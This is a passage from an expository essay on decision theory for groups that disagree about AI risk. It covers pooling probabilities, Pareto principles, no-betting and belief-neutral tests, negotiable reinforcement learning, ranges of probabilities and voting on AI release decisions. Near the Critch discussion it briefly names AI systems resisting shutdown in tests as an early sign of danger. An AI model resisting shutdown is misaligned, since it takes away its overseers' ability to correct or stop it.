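| Third | 10.05% | 9.95% |

The further along the digit is, the closer both come to 10%, and the same happens for any beliefs that vary smoothly. The mathematician Henri Poincaré used this idea to explain why people can agree on the odds at roulette without knowing exactly how the wheel behaves. The economist Mark Machina later named it almost-objective uncertainty.

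Pivato and Tchouante consider pairs of acts that depend on ever later digits. Their first principle is that if every member's preference eventually settles on one act, the group's must not settle on the other. If all the members also rank at least one pair of lotteries the same way, the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with no negative weights. The group can pool the members' probabilities in any way, unless it also adopts a second principle that requires linear pooling.

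Private information doesn't undermine this principle. Someone who learns that data centres will use less than half of the world's electricity has to revise her probabilities for the first digit of that share, but she hardly has to change those for the tenth. Restricted Pareto is less stable, because the events on which people agree change whenever someone learns something.

This principle is safe, but it never requires a group to respect an agreement about a real policy, because treaties don't depend on the tenth digit of a number. It supports adding up the members' utilities, but the council must still find a probability that monitoring will work. Separating values from probabilities in this way is sensible for a group deciding about AI, because the group can choose a pooling rule that suits its evidence without reopening the question of values.

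### Blocking bets and allowing other agreements

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose two conditions for an outsider to accept that a trade makes everyone better off. Everyone it affects must prefer it given their own beliefs, and there must be a single set of probabilities under which they would all still prefer it.

The bet between Ann and Bill on the price of oil fails this test, because they couldn't both expect to gain if they agreed on the probability. A deal to fund a start-up passes. Agnes is 90% sure that her company will succeed and make $10 million, but she won't risk $1 million of her own. Barry thinks it has only a 30% chance. He invests the $1 million in return for half the profit, and expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. The deal doesn't depend on their disagreement, since both would also want it if Barry were as optimistic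 as Agnes.

The halt treaty fails the no-betting test. Member 1 would prefer it to licensing only if monitoring had more than a 50% chance of working, and member 2 only if the chance were lower. The original duel fails too, because each man would need more than an 83% chance of winning, and they can't both have that. Dietrich's version of the duel passes. If both men held the first gentleman's beliefs, fighting would be worth 0.10 to him and 0.15 to his opponent, who has nothing to lose. Yet both of Dietrich's groups refuse that duel before the news. A group that averages utilities therefore can't promise to respect every agreement that passes the test.

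Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, consider a planner who is sure that some people's beliefs are distorted, for instance by overconfidence, but can't tell whose. She counts one option as worse than another only if it has lower total expected utility under every weighted average of the individuals' beliefs.

Their example is a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson about what was inside a pillow. Joe was 90% sure the filling was natural, and Bob was 90% sure it was artificial. The loser would pay the winner $100, and the winner would spend $50 replacing the pillow, which they had to cut open. Each expected to gain 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = $35. But together they would lose $50 whatever the filling was, so the planner can call the bet wasteful without knowing who was right.

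Now suppose that Bob thinks the filling is probably poisonous, and that removing a poisonous pillow would be worth $100 to the public. Cutting the pillow open is worthwhile under Bob's beliefs but wasteful under Joe's, so the criterion doesn't rank the two options.

The table applies both tests, and equal averaging, to five agreements. The last concerns a scheme to inspect AI companies. The scheme costs 1 and cuts the probability of a catastrophe by a tenth, and a catastrophe would cost 10,000. A sceptic who puts that probability at 0.12% expects the scheme to save 1.2, and a concerned member who puts it at 20% expects it to save 200, so both support it.

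| What everyone prefers | Equal linear averages | No-betting test | Belief-neutral criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original duel | refuse | fails | duel is worse |
| Dietrich's duel, before the news | refuse | passes | no ranking |
| Halt treaty over licensing | license | fails | no ranking |
| AI race over a halt | halt | fails | race is worse |
| Inspection scheme | inspect | passes | scheme is better |

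The race is the clearest case for Brunnermeier and colleagues' approach. The developers' average utility was negative whoever won, so a regulator could conclude that the race was harmful to the two of them taken together without making its own forecast. Failing the no-betting test only removes one argument for the race and doesn't show that a halt is better.

Neither test helps much with the basic choice between building and delay. Suppose members' probabilities of catastrophe run from 0.12% to 20%, and they agree on how bad it would be. The belief-neutral criterion ranks building above delay if catastrophe is less than 4 times as bad as the benefits are good, and delay above building if it is more than about 830 times as bad. Between those limits, where most of the argument lies, it doesn't rank the two options.

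The no-betting test has the opposite fault, because every unanimous decision to build passes it. The test requires only that there is some belief that would lead every member to build if they all held it. If all the members prefer the benefits to delay, the belief that catastrophe is impossible meets this requirement, even if no member holds it and the evidence doesn't support it. The test was designed to detect bets between members, so it can miss a reckless decision that isn't a bet.

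Later papers extend both approaches. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that the no-betting test may be too narrow for people without precise probabilities. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) studies how a planner should choose a belief when she fears that everyone's beliefs are distorted.

### Putting utilities on one scale

Equal averaging and the belief-neutral ranking both add up utilities, so they need a common scale. Restricted Pareto doesn't supply one, because it doesn't fix the weights on members' utilities. Brandl points out that the result can therefore fail to restrict the group's utility function at all. In a group with at least as many members as there are outcomes, the members' utilities usually differ enough that the right weights can produce any utility function.

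Brandl imposes six conditions that leave no weights to choose. One applies when a member who was indifferent about everything forms preferences. If the group was indifferent between two acts, and its beliefs and hers agree on how likely each act is to lead to each outcome, the group must adopt her preference between them. Under another condition, the group's ranking of a set of acts cannot depend on the members' views of redundant acts, which every member thinks are exactly as good as one already in the set. The remaining conditions include treating all members alike and letting no member impose her beliefs on the group.

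Only one rule meets the conditions, except in groups whose members all have the same or exactly opposite values. Under this rule, the group averages its members' probabilities and adds up their utilities, after scaling each member's utilities so that the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1. Brandl calls this rule belief-averaging and relative utilitarianism.

The rule limits each person's influence. On this scale, delay is worth 0.5 to Ada and Ben, halfway between catastrophe at −10 and full benefits at 10. It is worth 0.8 to Cora, who put catastrophe at −40, so the average is 0.6. The average probability of catastrophe is 0.3, which makes building worth 0.7 to the board, so the board builds. With the scale in the first section, Cora could have reversed that decision by putting catastrophe at −55. Here she couldn't reverse it with any number, because delay can't be worth more than 1 to her,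 which keeps the average at or below 0.67, less than the 0.7 for building.

This protects the board from members who exaggerate, but it also prevents Cora from making her view count for more if catastrophe really would be far worse for her than for the others. Brandl acknowledges that some outcomes have far-reaching consequences for some people and minor ones for others. A group could respond by weighting members unequally, but it would then have to answer the ethical question that the rule was meant to settle.

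The scale also depends on which outcomes are listed, so adding an outcome that no option could cause can change the council's choice. Suppose the council adds permanent tyranny, which is such an outcome. Member 2 thinks tyranny is exactly as bad as extinction, so member 2's scale stays the same. Member 1 thinks tyranny is as far below extinction as flourishing is above it. On member 1's new scale, tyranny is 0, extinction rises to 0.5 and the present rises from 0.9 to 0.95. The council's average for the present becomes 0.625 and building becomes worth 0.6625, so building now ranks above the present. With a 40% chance that monitoring works, the treaty is worth 0.6475 and licensing 0.64, so the council switches from licensing to the treaty.

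Brandl answers that the list must include every member's best and worst possible outcomes, and that the group should then keep it fixed. This is harder for AI than for a household budget, because people disagree about whether the worst case for AI is extinction or something worse. The council should settle its list before it knows which policy a longer or shorter list would favour.

### What a group deciding about AI would need to know

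Restricted Pareto applies only when probabilities match exactly. If one council member lowered their probability that building leads to flourishing from 55% to 54%, the principle would no longer cover any choice that involved building. In the adversarial collaboration, the two camps' probabilities of catastrophe differed by more than a factor of a hundred, so the principle would apply directly to very few AI policies.

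A council can find out what its members value by asking each one what chance of flourishing, with extinction as the alternative, would be just as good as the present. Everyone can accept the stated odds for the sake of the question, however much they disagree about AI. Member 1 would answer 90% and member 2 would answer 30%, and these are their utilities for the present. The council would still have to decide how much to trust each member's beliefs about monitoring.

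The no-betting test requires much less information about probabilities. To see that the treaty fails it, the council needs to know only that one member values the present more than building and the other values it less. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler wanted such a test because outsiders can often observe what traders want but not exactly what they believe. The test suits a negotiation in which governments state their aims and keep their intelligence secret. To apply the belief-neutral criterion, the council must know the range of the members' probabilities and have a common scale for their utilities, but it does not have to decide who is right.

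A linear-geometric group has the most requirements. It needs each member's probability for every state, and it must settle the list of states in advance because dividing catastrophe into separate causes changes the result.

All these methods also assume that a group can tell beliefs from values. Choices alone may not reveal the difference, as Duffie noted about investors, but a council can ask its members. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler point out that someone thinking of retiring to Greenland in twenty years would ask a climate expert how warm it will be, instead of studying the expert's bets. But members who know how the council will use their answers have a reason to distort them, and nobody can check a probability of catastrophe in time to detect the distortion.

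## Groups without a single shared probability

Linear-linear and linear-geometric rules give a group one probability for each event, and both can overrule a preference that every member shares. A group can try to avoid this by giving up the single probability. It can keep each member's beliefs together with that member's values, or it can hold a range of probabilities.

### Adding up expected utilities

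A group that uses ex ante aggregation averages its members' own expected utilities, so it never overrules a unanimous preference. But it may choose an act that it regards as worse than another whatever happens.

Suppose Dora and Eli must decide whether to build a powerful AI system. Dora wants control of it to stay in a few hands, Eli wants control to spread, and each is 90% sure of getting the outcome they want. Waiting is worth 0 to both.

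| | Building, if control stays concentrated | Building, if control spreads | Probability that control stays concentrated | Expected utility of building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 1 | −5 | 90% | 0.4 |
| Eli | −5 | 1 | 10% | 0.4 |
| Average | −2 | −2 | 50% | 0.4 ex ante, −2 ex post |

Ex ante aggregation favours building, because both members expect a utility of 0.4 from it. But one of them will be badly disappointed, and their average utility will be −2 whether or not control spreads. A group that judges outcomes by average utility therefore could not justify building under any probability.

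The choice to build violates statewise dominance, the principle that a group should prefer an act if it judges the act's outcome better in every state. Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, argue that statewise dominance and the Pareto principle are both attractive, and that neither should always take priority. In the duel between two gentlemen, statewise dominance gives the more sensible answer, which is to forbid the duel. Their other example favours the Pareto principle. A father can pay for a three-year degree for each of his two children, or for eight years of study for whichever child does better in the next school test. Each child thinks their chance of winning is only one third, so each expects about 2.7 years of study from the contest and would rather have the three-year degree. But whoever wins, the contest produces eight years of education in total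 instead of six, so a father who followed statewise dominance would impose it on two children who don't want it.

Ceron and Vergopoulos propose a weaker demand. The group must rank one act at least as high as another if every member does and the group also judges its outcome at least as good in every state. Together with some standard conditions, this leads to a compromise rule:

score = γ × (average of the members' own expected utilities) + (1 − γ) × (the group's expected utility)

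The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the group defers to its members. If each gentleman is 85% sure of winning, the group forbids the duel when γ is below 20/21. It pays for both degrees when γ is above 3/4, so any γ between 3/4 and 20/21 gives the intuitive answer in both cases.

The rule is less convincing for Dora and Eli. Building the AI system scores 0.4γ − 2(1 − γ), which is positive if γ is above 5/6. A group with γ at 0.9 would forbid the duel but build the system, although the average utility is −2 in both cases. The only difference is that the gentlemen are each 85% sure of success and Dora and Eli are each 90% sure, so people who are more overconfident are more likely to get their way.

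The compromise also needs a probability for calculating the group's own expected utility, and the theorem doesn't determine which one. In effect, the group acts as an extra member with its own beliefs. The choice of probability makes no difference in these examples, because the average utility is the same in every state, but in most decisions the group would still have to choose a pooling rule.

### Shifting weight to whoever predicts better

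Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studies a further consequence of ex ante aggregation for groups that will learn something before they act. Critch's motivation is that rival countries might prefer to share one powerful AI system instead of racing to build their own, and would have to agree on how it should treat their interests.

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects a value of 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this to an equal split, which is worth 20 to each. They have in effect made a bet on the colour, although neither cares about the colour itself.

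A robot that gave their utilities fixed weights could not carry out this policy. It would always give Bob the cake if Alice's weight were below one third, always give Alice the cake if her weight were above two thirds, and otherwise always split it. (At exactly one third or two thirds it is indifferent between two of these, but no way of breaking the tie gives both of them 27.)

Critch proves that the weights must change with the evidence. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for one member without being worse for another, with each member judging by their own beliefs. Under any such policy, the group multiplies each member's weight by the probability they gave to what the group has observed. Raiffa's formula for linear pooling updates the weights on beliefs in the same way, but in Critch's result the weights on values change too. If the members share the same beliefs,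 the weights stay fixed and the result reduces to Harsanyi's theorem.

The halt treaty can be described as a policy of this kind. Suppose the council starts with equal weights and learns whether monitoring works before choosing to preserve the present or build. As under state-dependent utility, the weights become 7 to 1 in member 1's favour if monitoring works, and the council preserves the present. If monitoring fails, they become 3 to 1 in member 2's favour, and the council builds. The treaty has the same results. With fixed weights, the council could only preserve the present in both cases, build in both cases, or choose between these two policies at random. A fair coin toss between them would be worth 0.725 to member 1 and 0.425 to member 2. Both would do better under the treaty, at 0.795 and 0.525.

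Mathematically, the council acts as if it were unsure whether member 1 or member 2 is right about everything. A member's accurate forecasts then count as evidence for that member's values. Critch acknowledges that people usually consider it a mistake to mix "is" and "ought" in this way, but points out that members who refuse to do so will miss policies they would all prefer.

### Whether the loser would keep the agreement

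Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested such a policy on a simulated frozen lake. One of a software agent's two owners believed that its moves always succeeded and wanted it to reach goal 1. The other believed that each move had a 20% chance of failing and wanted it to reach goal 2. When moves always succeeded, the agent set out towards goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight successes in a row. The second owner had given those successes a probability of only 0.8⁸, or about 17%. In a run where moves could fail, the first move failed, and the weight of the owner who had thought failure impossible immediately fell to zero.

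Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing owner would expect from the agent at each step, because a party that expects little may stop cooperating. The second owner's expectations stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply, while the first owner's collapsed after one move.

Members of a real council would face the same temptation. If monitoring works, the treaty gives member 2 the present, worth 0.3, when building would be worth 0.55. Member 2 signed because monitoring seemed likely to fail, and it no longer has that reason to comply. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) accepts that such agreements help only if the parties still uphold them after the implicit bets are settled. Companies can rely on courts to enforce their contracts, but governments in an AI treaty would need some other reason to comply, such as a penalty for leaving or a payment to whoever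 loses.

A further defect of betting on extinction is that nobody would survive to benefit from having predicted it. Suppose two members start with equal weights, and a concerned member gives extinction a 25% chance while a sceptic gives it 0.1%. If extinction happens, the concerned member's weight rises 250-fold relative to the sceptic's, but there are no decisions left to make. If it doesn't happen, the weights shift to about 4 to 3 in the sceptic's favour. The concerned member can therefore only lose influence from this bet, and should insist that weights depend on earlier signs of danger, such as whether AI systems resist being shut down in tests.

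Critch also assumes that the members know each other's beliefs and still don't want to change their own. If one member has private evidence, the others may want to offer that member more influence in return for sharing it. Members who know how the weights will change may also have a reason to misstate their beliefs, a problem Critch leaves for later work.

An agreement is still a bet when everyone keeps it. The directors of an AI company would be making that bet on behalf of the public, which gains nothing from having its interests weighted by how accurately a director forecasts.

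### Holding a range of probabilities

A group can keep several probabilities instead of combining its members' probabilities into one. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, one person puts the chance of something at 20%, another puts it at 40%, and the group's opinion is the whole range from 20% to 40%. More generally, the group could keep every weighted average of its members' probability assignments.

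Such a set meets four of the five demands on pooling rules that no single probability assignment can meet together. No member dictates the result, and if all the members agree, the set contains only their shared opinion. The range for an event runs from the members' lowest probability to their highest, so it depends only on their probabilities for that event. The two experts who agreed on a 21% chance of catastrophe but disagreed about its cause would have a group opinion of exactly 21% for catastrophe and 1% to 20% for each cause.

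The order of pooling and updating doesn't matter either, provided that every member gave the evidence a probability above zero. In the example of the failed alignment test, the probability of catastrophe ranges from 10% to 60% whichever comes first. Updating changes the weights in each average, but the set already contains the averages for all possible weights.

The set does not preserve independence, because it includes the linear pool that gave two safeguards a 13% chance of failing together. The group could fix this by dropping the averages and keeping only its members' original opinions. It would then meet all five demands, but only because it would merely have listed what each member thinks.

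### Which agreements the group can respect

A set of probabilities may not determine a choice. *Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) calls a person's preference "unambiguous" if it holds under every probability the person finds plausible. If one act is better under some of those probabilities and worse under others, the person has no unambiguous preference between the two acts.

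They imagine that France puts the chance of 4°C of global warming under some policy between 10% and 50%, and Britain puts it between 40% and 60%. If the European Commission must share every unambiguous preference that the two governments have in common, it can use only probabilities that fall in both ranges, from 40% to 50%.

To see why, suppose that only Britain cares whether it gets a new flood barrier. Britain thinks the chance of warming reaching 4°C is at least 40%, so it prefers getting the barrier if that happens to getting it with a known chance of 39%. France is indifferent, so the Commission must share Britain's preference. The Commission couldn't do so if it also considered a 30% chance of such warming plausible.

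When the ranges don't overlap, the Commission has to give one government's values no weight. Mongin's problem is the extreme case, in which each member's range is a single number. Danan and colleagues therefore suggest a weaker principle, common-taste Pareto, which applies only if all members have the same utilities for the outcomes, apart from the zero and unit of their scales. The Commission may then use any weighted average of probabilities that the governments find plausible, which can be anything from 10% to 60%. It could use these same probabilities if France's range were only 10% to 30%.

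Spurious unanimity arises only when members' values conflict, so common-taste Pareto never requires a group to respect it. The principle doesn't apply to the halt treaty, because the two members value the present differently. If the council uses the whole range of probabilities for monitoring, from 10% to 70%, and the average utility of 0.6 for the present, the treaty is worse than licensing by 0.04 at one end of the range and better by 0.02 at the other. The council no longer overrules its members, but it doesn't endorse their choice either. Dora and Eli's group would still refuse to build, because an average utility of −2 in both states is bad under every probability.

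Two recent theorems make it harder to go beyond common-taste Pareto. Danan and colleagues treat each probability as either plausible or not, but people usually find some probabilities more plausible than others. In Nakamura's model, a person can think one act at least as good as another even if its expected utility is lower under some probabilities, and the less plausible the probability, the larger the shortfall she can tolerate. Nakamura proves that a group respecting all unanimous preferences must ignore someone unless there is a probability that every member finds most plausible.

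Suppose two advisers both find every risk from 1% to 10% somewhat plausible, but one finds 3% most plausible and the other 4%. The group must have some probability under which it tolerates no shortfall. If that probability is 3%, the second adviser still tolerates a small shortfall under it, so she will accept some acts that matter only to her and that the group can't accept. The same happens to the first adviser if the group chooses 4%, and to both if it chooses anything else. Advisers on AI are very unlikely to agree exactly on a most plausible figure, so they have less common ground than their overlapping ranges suggest.

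The other theorem concerns members who withhold judgement. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Leo Kurata and Nakamura (December 2025) propose that if no member will say that one act is at least as good as another, the group shouldn't say so either. They prove that a group following this principle can count only one member's values, unless all the members it counts share one exact probability. Sharing a range is not enough, as the two politicians considering a reform show. Both had a range of 20% to 80%, and neither would say that the status quo was at least as good as the reform. But their average utility for the reform was −20 in both states, so a group that gave them equal weight would have to say that the status quo was at least as good.

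Kurata and Nakamura also restrict their principle to cases where members have the same values. Suppose both politicians value the reform at 30 in a good state and −70 in a bad one, so it beats the status quo only if the good state has more than a 70% chance. Ann thinks the chance is 60% to 80%, and Bob thinks it is 20% to 30%. Neither judges the reform to be at least as good as the status quo. Yet common-taste Pareto would let the group adopt 80% as its only probability and choose the reform.

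The restricted principle rules this out. For any probability from Ann's range and any from Bob's, the group's set must include some weighted average of the two. Here, the set must include at least one probability between 30% and 60%. So the group can't keep only the most convenient end of one member's range, though it could still adopt Ann's whole range and ignore Bob's.

### Choosing when the range is wide

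A range that includes everyone's opinion will often be too wide to settle a decision about AI. Suppose the board of Ada, Ben and Cora can license a system as well as build or delay it, and the board's average utilities match those of the lone director in the first section. The members' probabilities that the system is uncontrollable run from 10% to 70%.

| Act | Expected utility at 10% | Expected utility at 70% |
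|---|---|---|
| Build | 7 | −11 |
| License | 5 | −1 |
| Delay | 0 | 0 |

Building is best if the probability is below 20%, licensing if it is between 20% and 60%, and delay if it is above 60%. The board has no unambiguous preference between any two of these acts.

Danan and colleagues prove that almost any consistent way of completing such a ranking amounts to giving each act a score between its lowest and highest expected utility:

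score = α × lowest expected utility + (1 − α) × highest expected utility

Here α measures caution, and it may differ from act to act. If the board uses the same α for all three acts, it builds when α is below 1/6, licenses when α is between 1/6 and 5/6, and delays when α is above 5/6. The board still has to agree on α, and members who disagreed about the probability of catastrophe are likely to disagree about α too.

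The most cautious rule sets α to 1 and judges each act by its lowest expected utility. Danan and colleagues compare it to the precautionary principle. Alon and Gayer (2016), in *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors*, study groups that use this worst-case rule even though each member has an exact probability. In their approach, the group is uncertain which probability to use because its members disagree.

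The worst-case rule gives great influence to whoever has the most extreme view. The board delays because of Cora's 70% alone, and it would still delay if a hundred more directors joined and all said 10%. A group could exclude unreasonable probabilities, but it would then have to agree on which ones are unreasonable.

Caution does not always favour delay either. In the table, nothing happens if the board waits. Suppose instead that a rival will build the system anyway, so that delay leads to the same catastrophe, worth −20, if the system is uncontrollable. The lowest expected utility of delay is then 0.7 × (−20) = −14, and the worst-case rule recommends a licence, whose lowest expected utility is −1.

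Completing the ranking can also bring back Mongin's paradox. If the halt-treaty council uses the range from 10% to 70%, the lowest expected utility is 0.555 for the treaty and 0.565 for licensing. The highest is 0.585 for the treaty and 0.595 for licensing. The council therefore chooses licensing at any fixed degree of caution, even though both members think licensing is worse.

### Belief and plausibility

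Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief published in May by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests asking experts for more than a probability. Lohn compares AI risk to a six-sided die with three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. The degree of "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6, because only one side is known to have a star. The "plausibility" of a star is 4/6, because the three hidden sides might have stars too. The gap between the two figures comes from not knowing what is on the hidden sides. Someone asked for a probability might say 1/3, the share of visible sides that have a star.

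An expert's opinion about AI then consists of three numbers that sum to one: certainty that there will be a catastrophe, certainty that there won't, and ignorance. Belief in catastrophe is the first number, and the plausibility of catastrophe is the first plus the third. Lohn derives a probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two. An expert who says 25% might therefore mean (0.25, 0.75, 0), which involves no ignorance, or (0.001, 0.003, 0.996), which is almost entirely ignorance, and a policymaker would want to know which.

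Lohn shows how to combine opinions using the example of two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident that there will be a catastrophe. The result depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% mean, and on how the group handles conflict between the experts.

| What the remaining 85% and 80% mean | Combination rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 0.32 | 1 |
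| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, from experts who are only 30% reliable | Dempster's | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, from experts who are only 30% reliable | Yager's | 0.076 | 0.59 |

In the second and third rows, the experts' agreement is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 on no catastrophe. The other 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so belief in catastrophe becomes 0.03/0.71, or about 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which leaves belief at 0.03 and raises plausibility to 0.32.

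When the experts admit no ignorance, Dempster's rule gives the same answer as multiplicative pooling with a shared prior of 50%. It would combine probabilities of 15% and 20% into 4.2%. But if both experts had started at 1% and reached those figures on independent evidence, their combined probability should be about 81%. A group that uses Dempster's rule without asking where its experts started could therefore badly underestimate the risk of a rare event.

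Lohn admits that these rules sometimes give paradoxical results and cites a critique by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. Suppose one expert is 99% certain of a catastrophe from misalignment, another is 99% certain of one from misuse, and both agree that the two can't happen together. Each gives the remaining 1% to no catastrophe. That is the only outcome both experts consider possible, so Dempster's rule makes the group certain of it. Under Yager's rule, the group is almost totally ignorant of what will happen. This is safer, but it doesn't show that both experts expect a catastrophe.

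Lohn recommends geometric pooling for experts who have read the same evidence, partly because it satisfies external Bayesianity. This property means that a group gets the same result whether it pools its probabilities before or after updating on shared evidence. Lohn wrongly explains it as meaning that the order in which a group combines its experts doesn't matter, and says that averaging lacks it. Averaging passes the test that Lohn describes. If three experts say 10%, 20% and 60%, averaging the first two and then averaging the result with the third gives 37.5%. Averaging each of the first two with the third, and then averaging those results, also gives 37.5%.

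Geometric pooling satisfies external Bayesianity for ordinary probabilities, so that reason for recommending it still holds after the correction. But the property fails when the experts are partly ignorant. Suppose two experts have beliefs of 0.4 and 0.1 in catastrophe and are otherwise ignorant, and shared evidence then supports catastrophe to degree 0.5. If they pool as Lohn does and update by Dempster's rule, their combined belief is 0.61 when they pool first and 0.63 when they update first.

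Lohn advises policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and against one. This advice doesn't depend on these rules. The answers would help a group see whether its members disagree about the evidence or about how much they don't know. Lohn adds that high plausibility figures might motivate more aggressive policy. But any poorly understood outcome is plausible in this sense, including millions of deaths from delaying AI, so a group would need to ask the same questions about the harms of delay.

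## Voting on the action itself

A group that can't agree on a probability, or even on a range, can still vote on what to do. Each member weighs the evidence in their own way and reports only a verdict.

### A release rule

Suppose three directors of an AI company have agreed to release a new system only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1%. They put the chance at 0.1%, 0.5% and 25%.

| Method | Result | Decision |
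|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | two of the three estimates are below 1% | release |
| Linear pooling | 8.5% | refuse |
| Geometric pooling | 1.2% | refuse, narrowly |

A majority vote on whether the risk is below a threshold gives the same decision as comparing the median estimate with that threshold. The median here is 0.5%, and the vote would be two to one for release whether the third director's estimate was 2% or 100%. If each director is equally likely to be right, the linear pool is a better guide than the vote, and by voting the directors release a system whose risk is more than eight times what the rule allows.

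This insensitivity also protects the group from exaggeration. Under linear pooling, the third director can block the release alone by reporting any figure above 2.4%. Under geometric pooling, the first director can secure the release by lowering her figure from 0.1% to 0.06%. In a single vote between two options, a director cannot help the option she prefers by voting for the other one.

The vote also discards the evidence behind the estimates. Nehring notes that every member of a group may oppose a project on their own evidence, although all of them would support it if they pooled what they knew. For a dangerous system, the more worrying case is the reverse, where everyone supports release but would oppose it after pooling their evidence. Suppose all three directors start at 0.4%, and each sees a different test result that doubles the odds of catastrophe. Each then puts the chance at 0.8%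 and votes for release. But three independent tests multiply the odds by eight, which raises the probability to 3.1%, so the directors have unanimously approved a system that fails the company's own rule.

The 1% threshold makes sense only if catastrophe is about 99 times as bad as the benefits are good, which is a value judgment. Directors who disagree about it can drop the threshold and vote directly on release. The second director, who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.5%, would then vote against release if she thought catastrophe was 1,000 times as bad as the benefits are good. Voting this way doesn't require a common utility scale but, as with the opinion polls, the count doesn't show why anyone voted "no".

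### The discursive dilemma

Companies and governments usually have to explain their decisions, so a panel may also vote on its reasons. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit showed how this can go wrong. Mongin (2005), in *Logical Aggregation, Probabilistic Aggregation and Social Choice*, retells their example of three judges who must decide whether a valid contract existed and whether the defendant broke it. The same pattern of votes can arise on a panel that will release an AI system only if its safeguards work and its benefits justify the remaining risk.

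| Member | The safeguards work | The benefits justify the remaining risk | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every member is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise, and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This is the discursive dilemma. The panel has to choose between voting on the premises, which leads to release, and voting on the conclusion, which leads to refusal.

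Other voting rules have this problem too. Mongin reports a theorem about rules that give a complete and consistent set of answers whatever the members think, and that decide each proposition only from the members' views on that proposition. Any such rule is a dictatorship unless it always gives the same answers. Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees proved this in 2003 and Franz Dietrich in 2004, for slightly different sets of propositions.

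The demand about separate propositions is eventwise independence applied to yes-or-no answers. It leads to linear pooling when the answers are probabilities, but to dictatorship when they can only be "yes" or "no". Mongin concludes that the impossibility comes more from the yes-or-no format than from the demands themselves. Wagner's theorem about whole percentages gave the same result for a similar reason, since a yes-or-no answer is the coarsest kind of rounding. The panel could therefore escape the dilemma about the safeguards by reporting probabilities. But whether the benefits justify the risk is partly a question of value, which can't be answered with a probability.

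The choice between the two votes affects how cautious the panel is. Suppose both premises have right answers, and each of the three members independently judges each premise correctly 70% of the time. The chance of release is then as follows.

| What is true | Voting on the premises | Voting on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| Only one premise | 16.9% | 11.4% |
| Neither premise | 4.7% | 2.3% |

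A group that votes on the conclusion will wrongly release fewer systems but wrongly hold back more. That trade-off may be worthwhile if a wrong release could be catastrophic.

Voting on premises also gives members a reason to misreport their opinions. Member 2 thinks the safeguards work but opposes the release. By voting "no" on the safeguards as well, member 2 can make that premise fail and stop the release. The panel would then record that the safeguards don't work, even though two of its three members believe they do.

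### When the premises overrule everyone

In the dilemma above, one member favoured release, but with three premises, a panel that bases its decision on votes on each premise can reach a decision that no member supports. Nehring's example is a negligence case, but it also fits a panel that must be satisfied about misuse, control and benefits before it releases a system.

| Member | Safeguards against misuse work | The system stays under control | The benefits justify the remaining risk | Release |
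|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | ? |

Each premise passes by two votes to one, so a panel that decides by its votes on the premises releases the system even though all three members object. The panel could prevent this by requiring more than two thirds of the votes for each premise. If all three premises passed under that rule, fewer than a third of the members would have rejected each one, so at least one member would have accepted all three.

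Raising the voting threshold doesn't work for more complicated decisions. Suppose a panel votes on four safeguards and releases a system if it accepts at least two of them as working. All three members trust the first safeguard, and each also trusts a different one of the other three. Every member would release the system, but only the first safeguard wins a majority, so the panel refuses. If the panel instead accepted a safeguard whenever one member trusted it, it could release a system against every member's judgment. This would happen if two members each trusted a single, different safeguard and the third trusted none.

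Nehring proves that this is normal. If a decision depends on at least five premises, and no single premise is necessary or sufficient for a "yes", every non-dictatorial rule for deciding the premises separately can overrule a unanimous conclusion. Nehring assumes that accepting another premise never turns a "yes" into a "no".

Dividing the premises among experts makes the conflict easier to produce. Suppose a company's engineers decide whether the safeguards work and its board decides whether the benefits justify the risk. The engineers trust the safeguards but think the benefits are too small. The board thinks the benefits are large enough but doubts the safeguards. Both oppose release, but each approves the premise it is responsible for, so the company releases the system. Nehring credits the structure of this example to Dietrich and List. Assigning facts to one group and values to another,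 which made separate averaging attractive, can therefore override a unanimous preference under voting too.

Replacing "yes" and "no" with probabilities for the premises doesn't remove the conflict either. Suppose catastrophe can happen by three routes, each requiring an attempt and the failure of a safeguard, and all six events are independent. Each of three experts gives two of the events a 50% chance and the other four 10%. An expert whose two 50% figures fall on the same route puts the overall risk at 26%, while one whose 50% figures fall on different routes puts it at 11%. The company will release the system if the risk is below 20%.

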